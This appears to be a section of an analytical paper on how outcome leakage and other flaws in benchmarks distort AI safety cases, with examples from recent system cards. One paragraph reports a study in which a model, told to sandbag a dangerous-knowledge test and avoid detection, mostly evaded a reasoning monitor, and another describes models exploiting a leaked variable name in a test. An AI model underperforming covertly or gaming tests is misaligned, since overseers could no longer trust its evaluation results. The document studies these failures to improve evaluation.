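Some researchers assess construct validity by comparing many models' scores across many benchmarks. Two tests of the same ability should rank models similarly, which psychologists call convergent validity. Their rankings should also be more similar to each other than to rankings from tests of other abilities, which is discriminant validity. Bean and colleagues mention this kind of analysis as a way to separate an ability from unrelated skills that a task also requires, though they consider it less applicable to a single benchmark.

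Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, starts from the standard equation for such an analysis:

x = Lf + e

Here x is a model's list of benchmark scores, f is its hidden abilities, L is how much each benchmark depends on each ability, and e is measurement error. Kearns adds that abilities grow with model size and that scores follow an S-shaped curve as abilities grow. The data cover 4,395 language models and 19 reasoning tasks.

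In the standard version, one dominant ability accounted for 72 percent of the variation the tasks shared. In Kearns's version, two large ones accounted for 41 and 36 percent. Kearns concludes that the single general ability was mostly a stand-in for model size. But a version with the S-shaped curve and no term for size produced almost the same split as Kearns's, so the curve seems to explain most of the change. Kearns's version also had a lower average error in predicting scores on unseen tasks (1.156 against 1.473 for the main alternative), but the difference was not statistically significant.

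These methods do little to detect outcome leakage, which Kearns did not study. Correlations depend on how models rank, and a leak can raise every score while barely changing the ranking, as it did for the agents in HINDAUDIT. A leak shared by several benchmarks can even look like evidence of validity. If five legal benchmarks all use statements of facts from finished judgments, models that are good at picking up a judge's hints will do well on all five, and the scores will correlate.

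The analysis would be more useful if it included texts written before the outcome. If scores on a post-outcome legal test correlated more strongly with scores on a post-outcome medical test than with scores on a pre-outcome legal test, one plausible explanation would be that both post-outcome tests measure skill at detecting hindsight in the text. This comparison would require results from dozens of models on all three tests.

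### Costs and blind spots

The cost estimates are for a benchmark of about 400 cases and use the tribunal study's reading allowance of a minute and a half per claim.

| Protocol | Cost | Leak caught | Leak missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability audit | A few hours, no model runs | Fields written after the decision | Later edits under an early date; selection of cases |
| Partial-input baseline | Minutes to hours of computing | Cues in one part of the input | Cues that need two parts; hindsight in the part left out |
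| Expert marks and leakage gap | About 20 hours for two readers | Stated verdicts and obvious hints | Choice of facts; anything both readers overlook |
| Deletion of suspect words | A word list and a few model runs | Listed phrases the model relies on | Synonyms, symptoms and choice of facts |
| Paired-text comparison | Access to files; weeks of work if lawyers write new summaries | Hindsight in wording and in choice of facts | Memorised outcomes; selection that both texts share |
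| Registered forecasts | Months of waiting | Any leak that depends on the outcome already existing | Legitimately available shortcuts, such as the judge's name |

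## What a leaking benchmark does to a safety case

Whether a leak that changes a score by a few points matters depends on the conclusion someone draws from the score. In AI safety, the score often supports a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Nuclear operators and air traffic services wrote safety cases long before AI developers did.

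### From a score to a claim about risk

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a safety case for a widely deployed model. The sketch uses an inability argument, which the paper credits to Clymer and colleagues (2024): the system is safe enough to release because it can't do serious damage, whatever it attempts. The developer breaks this claim into capabilities the system must not have and gives evidence that it lacks each one. Goemans and colleagues worked out such an argument for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024). A developer following their template describes how an attacker could use the model, picks test tasks that stand in for the hard steps, and argues from the model's results that it would give too little help to matter.

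OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) shows how a developer uses a test score in such an argument. OpenAI rates a model "High" for biological risk if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. OpenAI assumes that laboratory skill is one of the main things novices lack, so it tests whether models can troubleshoot experiments. One of its tests is the 322-question Virology Capabilities Test, on which 36 virologists averaged 22.1 percent. OpenAI set its threshold at 31 percent, roughly what an expert at the 80th percentile scored. Astra scored 55.8 percent, and OpenAI treats it as High based on this and other evidence.

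The choice of threshold can matter more than a leak. OpenAI and Anthropic both use tests from the company Dyno Therapeutics in which a model predicts whether altered shells of a harmless virus will assemble. OpenAI's threshold is a rank correlation of 0.600. Its model Astra reached 0.528, while a simple method using ESM-2, an open protein model, reached 0.288. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 counts a result as notable if the model beats a simple use of ESM-2, which Mythos 5.1 did. The two versions of the test use different data and metrics, but Astra's result would also have been notable under Anthropic's rule. Neither developer concluded that its model had reached its threshold for novel weapons.

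In 2024 developers could still make inability arguments about most dangerous capabilities, but now they can make fewer. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as able to help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, and argues inability only for novel ones. OpenAI announced before Astra's release that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. An inability argument therefore fails once the developer's evidence no longer rules out the danger, even if nobody has proved that the model is dangerous.

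### Which way the error points

Suppose a test has a threshold of 50 percent, and a model that would score 42 percent on clean text scores 56 because of leaks. A developer arguing that the model lacks a dangerous ability would have to give up a true claim. A hospital that wants the model to triage patients, or a laboratory that wants it to review research proposals, would wrongly conclude from the same score that the model is good enough.

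| Clean score | Score with leaks | "The model is below 50" | "The model is at least 50" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 44 | Accepted, rightly | Rejected, rightly |
| 42 | 56 | Rejected, wrongly | Accepted, wrongly |
| 60 | 74 | Rejected, rightly | Accepted, rightly |

The leak changes the verdict only when

clean score < threshold ≤ clean score + leakage

With 14 points of leakage, that range is clean scores from 36 to just under 50. Below it, a leaking test strengthens an inability argument, because the model failed even with the leaked information.

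A needless failure is usually the less harmful of the two errors, but it may lead the developer to restrict a useful model or add filters that block legitimate work. The developer may also be tempted to subtract 14 points and declare the model safe. If the 14 is an estimate and the true effect could be anything from 7 to 21 points, the clean score lies between 35 and 49. For an inability argument, the developer should subtract the smallest plausible leak, which leaves 49 and almost no room for sampling error. To argue for using the model in triage, the developer should subtract the largest, which leaves 35.

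OpenAI already makes a cautious correction of this kind. Its models refuse some biology questions, which lowers their scores, so it also reports a score that counts every refusal as correct. The table gives both scores for the four tests relevant to the High level.

| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
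| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions on the tacit knowledge test correctly, and the adjustment, which counts refusals as correct, added 16. Only the adjusted score is above the threshold. Counting refusals this way is sensible when the claim is that a model lacks an ability, but it would make no sense for a hospital to count every patient a triage system declined to assess as a correct assessment.

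### When experts read the same leaking text

All four thresholds in the table come from experts who took the test. If the questions leak, the threshold moves too, and the direction of the error is harder to determine. Two hypothetical cases show how.

| Who is better at using the leak | Model, clean | Experts, clean | Model, leaking | Experts, leaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 42 | 50 | 56 | 54 |
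| Experts | 52 | 50 | 58 | 64 |

In the first case, the model seems to outperform the experts although it is 8 points worse, so a claim of competence would wrongly pass. In the second, the model is slightly better than the experts but seems 6 points worse. An inability argument that uses the experts' score as its threshold would wrongly pass, even though the leak raised the model's score.

A leak could help a model more than it helps human experts, or the reverse. In the employment tribunal study, a classifier trained on thousands of summaries outscored law students who had read summaries with the same leaks. But an experienced scientist may be better than a model at guessing what a colleague had in mind when writing a question.

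Outcome leakage could affect two of OpenAI's tests, ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench. In both, the writer introduces an error into a laboratory procedure and describes the failed result, and the model has to work out what went wrong or how to fix it. The writer knows the cause while choosing which signs of failure to mention, like a doctor writing a case report after the diagnosis. A real failed experiment comes with irrelevant details, and sometimes nobody finds the cause. OpenAI based TroubleshootingBench on procedures that are not available online, which guards against memorisation but not against hindsight.

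OpenAI could test for outcome leakage by giving both the model and the experts descriptions that researchers wrote in their notebooks before they found the fault. The result would probably not change Astra's rating. Its only score below the threshold is on ProtocolQA, and OpenAI treats the model as High because of its other three scores.

### When both models read the same leaking text

Developers also compare a new model with the previous one. Anthropic does so throughout its biology assessment and reports modest gains over Mythos 5. If a leak added the same number of points to both models' scores, the difference between them would stay the same. HINDAUDIT, the audit of hospital benchmarks, found that the ranking of agents hardly depended on the text.

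But a model can't gain from a leak on a question it would have answered correctly anyway. Suppose the text gives away the answer in a share q of cases, these cases are as hard as the rest, and the model notices every time:

score with leaks = clean score + q × (1 − clean score)

With q at 0.24, the leak raises an old model's score from a clean 42 percent to 56, and a new model's from a clean 70 percent to 77, so a real improvement of 28 points looks like 21. In a safety case, the argument that the new model adds little risk because it is hardly better than the old one would then look stronger than it is.

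The models may also differ in how much they exploit a shortcut. HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 physician-written conversations, is an example, though the shortcut is answer length rather than a leak. Longer answers have more chances to meet its rubric's criteria. Anthropic reports 74.2 percent for Claude Fable 5.1, or 62.1 after a correction for length. OpenAI reports 68.2 percent for Astra, or 64.7 after correction. Fable is 6 points ahead before the correction and 2.6 points behind after it. If both companies used the same length penalty, Fable's answers were about twice as long as Astra's. These figures show that a shortcut open to both models can raise one model's score more than the other's. They do not establish which model gives better medical advice, because the companies ran the test separately and Anthropic used its own model as the grader.

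### Tests that withhold too much

Designers can also remove too much information when they fix leaks. Suppose a model would score 53 percent with all the information a real attacker would have, but scores 45 percent on the edited questions. If the threshold is 50 percent, the inability argument wrongly succeeds. This error is harder to notice than a leak because the test looks strict and the result is reassuring.

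OpenAI has stopped relying on OPQA, a test of AI research ability, partly because a review found that some of its problems could not be solved under test conditions. If 10 percent of the questions are unsolvable, a model that answers 54 percent of the solvable ones correctly scores 48.6 percent overall, which is below a threshold of 50 percent.

Grading errors can lower a model's score in the same way. Anthropic plans to retire a test in which models try to design DNA fragments that get past screening by companies that make DNA to order. The automatic grading may reject designs that would work and accept designs that would not produce a functional virus. So although Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for one of ten pathogens, that result is weak evidence either way.

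It is also unclear how much of a model's memory a dangerous-capability test should exclude. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, into working attacks. Astra scored 100 percent. In one task it failed to exploit the assigned flaw, but recalled a different published one and used that to run its own code. OpenAI warns that contamination may have inflated the score. The warning is fair if the claim is that Astra can attack software in new ways. But if the claim is about attacks on computers that haven't been updated, remembering published flaws is part of the dangerous ability, and a test that excluded it would understate the risk.

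OpenAI built a second version from flaws disclosed after Astra's training cutoff. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post, the model scored 39.0 percent on it. The 61-point difference is not a reliable measure of contamination, because the original test gives partial credit, while OpenAI describes the newer results as rates of full code execution. The newer flaws may also be harder to exploit.

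A model could also lower its own score. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, the model's accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11 percent of the questions it had deliberately got wrong. OpenAI concludes that it would probably be unable to catch covert underperformance reliably. The result does not show that Astra underperforms without being told to, but it makes a low score weaker evidence of inability than it used to be, even on a benchmark with no leakage.

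### What developers rely on and what they report about leaks

OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for biology if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or carry out the whole process without human help. Four tests support its conclusion that Astra is below this level. In each test, the model predicts the results of laboratory experiments. Three of the tests are new and use unpublished data, and their thresholds are preliminary and based partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

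One of the new tests comes close to the pre-outcome designs described earlier. Researchers let a virus and the bacterial DNA it interacts with evolve for 30 days and sequenced both daily. At each checkpoint, the model receives only the data collected so far and predicts which mutations will appear next. Because the data were recorded before those mutations appeared, nobody could have shaped the input to fit the result. Passing required an error of 9.40 or lower. Astra's error was 13.13, and a version trained not to refuse had an error of 12.58.

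OpenAI also describes a leak it found in an older test. The model received five candidate proteins and had to find those that bind to a target. Exactly one always did, but the test was not meant to reveal this. Some unfinished versions of the model inferred it from a variable in the test environment whose name contained "single_true". Reading the model's transcripts revealed the leak, which a check of the proteins would have missed. If the task was to name the binder, guessing with this information would score 20 percent, two thirds of the way to the 30 percent threshold. The released model scored 0, so the leak cannot have raised its score, and OpenAI has retired the test.

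Anthropic relies less on test scores. A model reaches its threshold for novel weapons if it can replace one of the few world-leading specialists such a project would need. Anthropic uses unpublished sequences in its automated tests for this threshold to avoid contamination, but calls its automated biology tests "necessary but not sufficient". The main evidence is that experts found the model short of original ideas and poor at strategic judgment. Biology experts gave it a median score of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means help comparable to a world-leading expert's, and no expert has yet given any model a 4.

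These ratings have no answer key that could leak, but they come from few people and vary a lot. Two chemistry experts rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. The experts were also rating scenarios that they themselves had developed with the model. An exercise on crop disease, in which all participants had the model's help, gave less reassuring results. Graders could not reliably tell plans by teams with plant disease specialists from plans by general biologists, and seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model.

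Anthropic no longer runs its older automated tests for the risk that AI might automate AI research, because recent models had beaten the best human scores on many of them. It relies instead on its staff's experience of working with the model and on measures of how fast its research is progressing. OpenAI still uses tests for this risk. In one, Astra fixed 32 of 41 real bugs from the company's own experiments, which is below OpenAI's threshold. If some task descriptions contain hints from the researchers who had found the bugs, removing those hints would lower the score, and it would still be below the threshold.

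ConductAtlas, which summarises company policies, reports that Google DeepMind requires a corporate governance body to approve a safety case for critical capabilities before general release. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* reports that the company has also introduced lower warning levels, so that assessment and mitigation start before a model reaches a critical level. Each added level is another threshold at which a leak could change the result.

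In March, the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and based its confidence partly on weeks of public use without major incidents. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR found that Anthropic did not adequately support its argument that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of automating research.

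Anthropic's September system card rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low rather than very low, because incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had increased the company's uncertainty. When an argument for low risk rests on what the models cannot do, tests that understate their capabilities are a much more serious threat to it than leaks that raise their scores.

### Medical and legal benchmarks

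These arguments about catastrophic risk do not appear to use benchmarks of medical or legal judgment. OpenAI reports HealthBench in a chapter on health, separate from its assessment of severe risks. Anthropic reports HealthBench and the Legal Agent Benchmark as measures of general capability. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, machine-learning research and misalignment, but not the practice of medicine or law. The Frontier Model Forum's industry report *Frontier Capability Assessments* likewise defines these assessments by their relevance to threats like weapons and cyberattacks.

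The medical and legal tests that these developers report also differ from the ones where researchers have found the most outcome leakage. In the Legal Agent Benchmark, a model receives a set of files and a short request, as if from a partner at a law firm, and has to produce a document rather than predict a ruling. Fable 5.1 met 90.8 percent of the grading criteria but met all of them in only 19.1 percent of tasks, and the second figure is the relevant one for a firm that wants to send out documents unchecked.

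A leaking medical or legal benchmark matters mainly to hospitals, courts, law firms and their regulators, who need to know whether a system is good enough to use. Leakage is dangerous here because it can make an inadequate system look good enough. Catastrophic-risk arguments instead rely on tests of expert judgment in biology, cybersecurity and AI research, usually to support the claim that a model is not good enough to be dangerous.

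### Evidence from new cases

OpenAI's strongest evidence about Astra's cyber capabilities came from software in current use. Its experts gave the model a widely used browser and an operating system and asked it to find unreported flaws. They supervised it for safety but gave it no ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on a version of the browser that lacked some protections, and 12 hours later it had one on the official release. It also broke into the operating system's core within 12 hours. Because the flaws were unreported, the model could not have got them from memory or from the wording of the task.

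Passing such a test is good evidence that a model has an ability, but failing would have been weaker evidence that it lacks one, since the model might have passed with another 12 hours or a better prompt.

Utah has been collecting evidence on new cases in medicine through a pilot with Doctronic, in which an AI system renews existing prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* sets out a phased rollout and does not let the system issue new prescriptions or change treatment plans. According to Drug Topics (2026), the AI will decide independently in later phases, and data on how often it agrees with doctors will probably influence future law.

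The cases are new, so the system has no finished case report to read. But the number of cases that physicians check limits what each phase can show. If a check of n independent cases finds no errors, the highest error rate that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence is about

3 / n

If no errors are found, the 95 percent upper bound on the error rate is about 3 percent after 100 cases and 0.6 percent after 500. A physician who found no errors in 100 renewals could still be supervising a system that gets one in 40 wrong.

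Approval is also a weaker standard than an independent decision. A physician who sees the system's decision first may accept a renewal they would otherwise have refused. The model's answer then influences the label, the reverse of the usual leak, and raises the measured agreement. Utah could measure this effect by having physicians decide on a random sample of renewals before seeing the system's decisions. Neither kind of agreement shows whether the treatment worked, which would require following up with the patients.

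### What to disclose about a test's inputs

A reader of a safety case can't tell which way a score errs without knowing how the developer made the test. For each test that supports a claim, the developer should report:

- Who wrote the input, when, and whether they knew the answer. For a troubleshooting question, that includes whether the description of the failure comes from a laboratory notebook or from the person who planted the error.
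- What a guesser would score, and what the model scores when the part of the input it should need is missing.
- Where the threshold comes from. If it comes from people, the developer should say whether they saw the same text as the model, and how much time and which tools they had.
- What the test withholds that a real user or attacker would have, and how many of the questions an expert has solved under the same conditions.
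- The estimated leakage with its margin of error, and which end of that range the argument uses.
- What the model could have memorised or looked up. Anthropic gives June 2026 as the knowledge cutoff of Fable 5.1 and publishes the list of websites it blocked during Humanity's Last Exam.
- Which tests or questions the developer dropped, why, and what the model scored on them. OpenAI did this for the protein test with the revealing variable name.

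Publishing the questions could help an attacker, particularly in biology. OpenAI already withholds the details of its biological threat scenarios from the public and shares them with selected outside experts. Developers could give the same experts the test inputs and let them state publicly whether the people who wrote the questions knew the answers.
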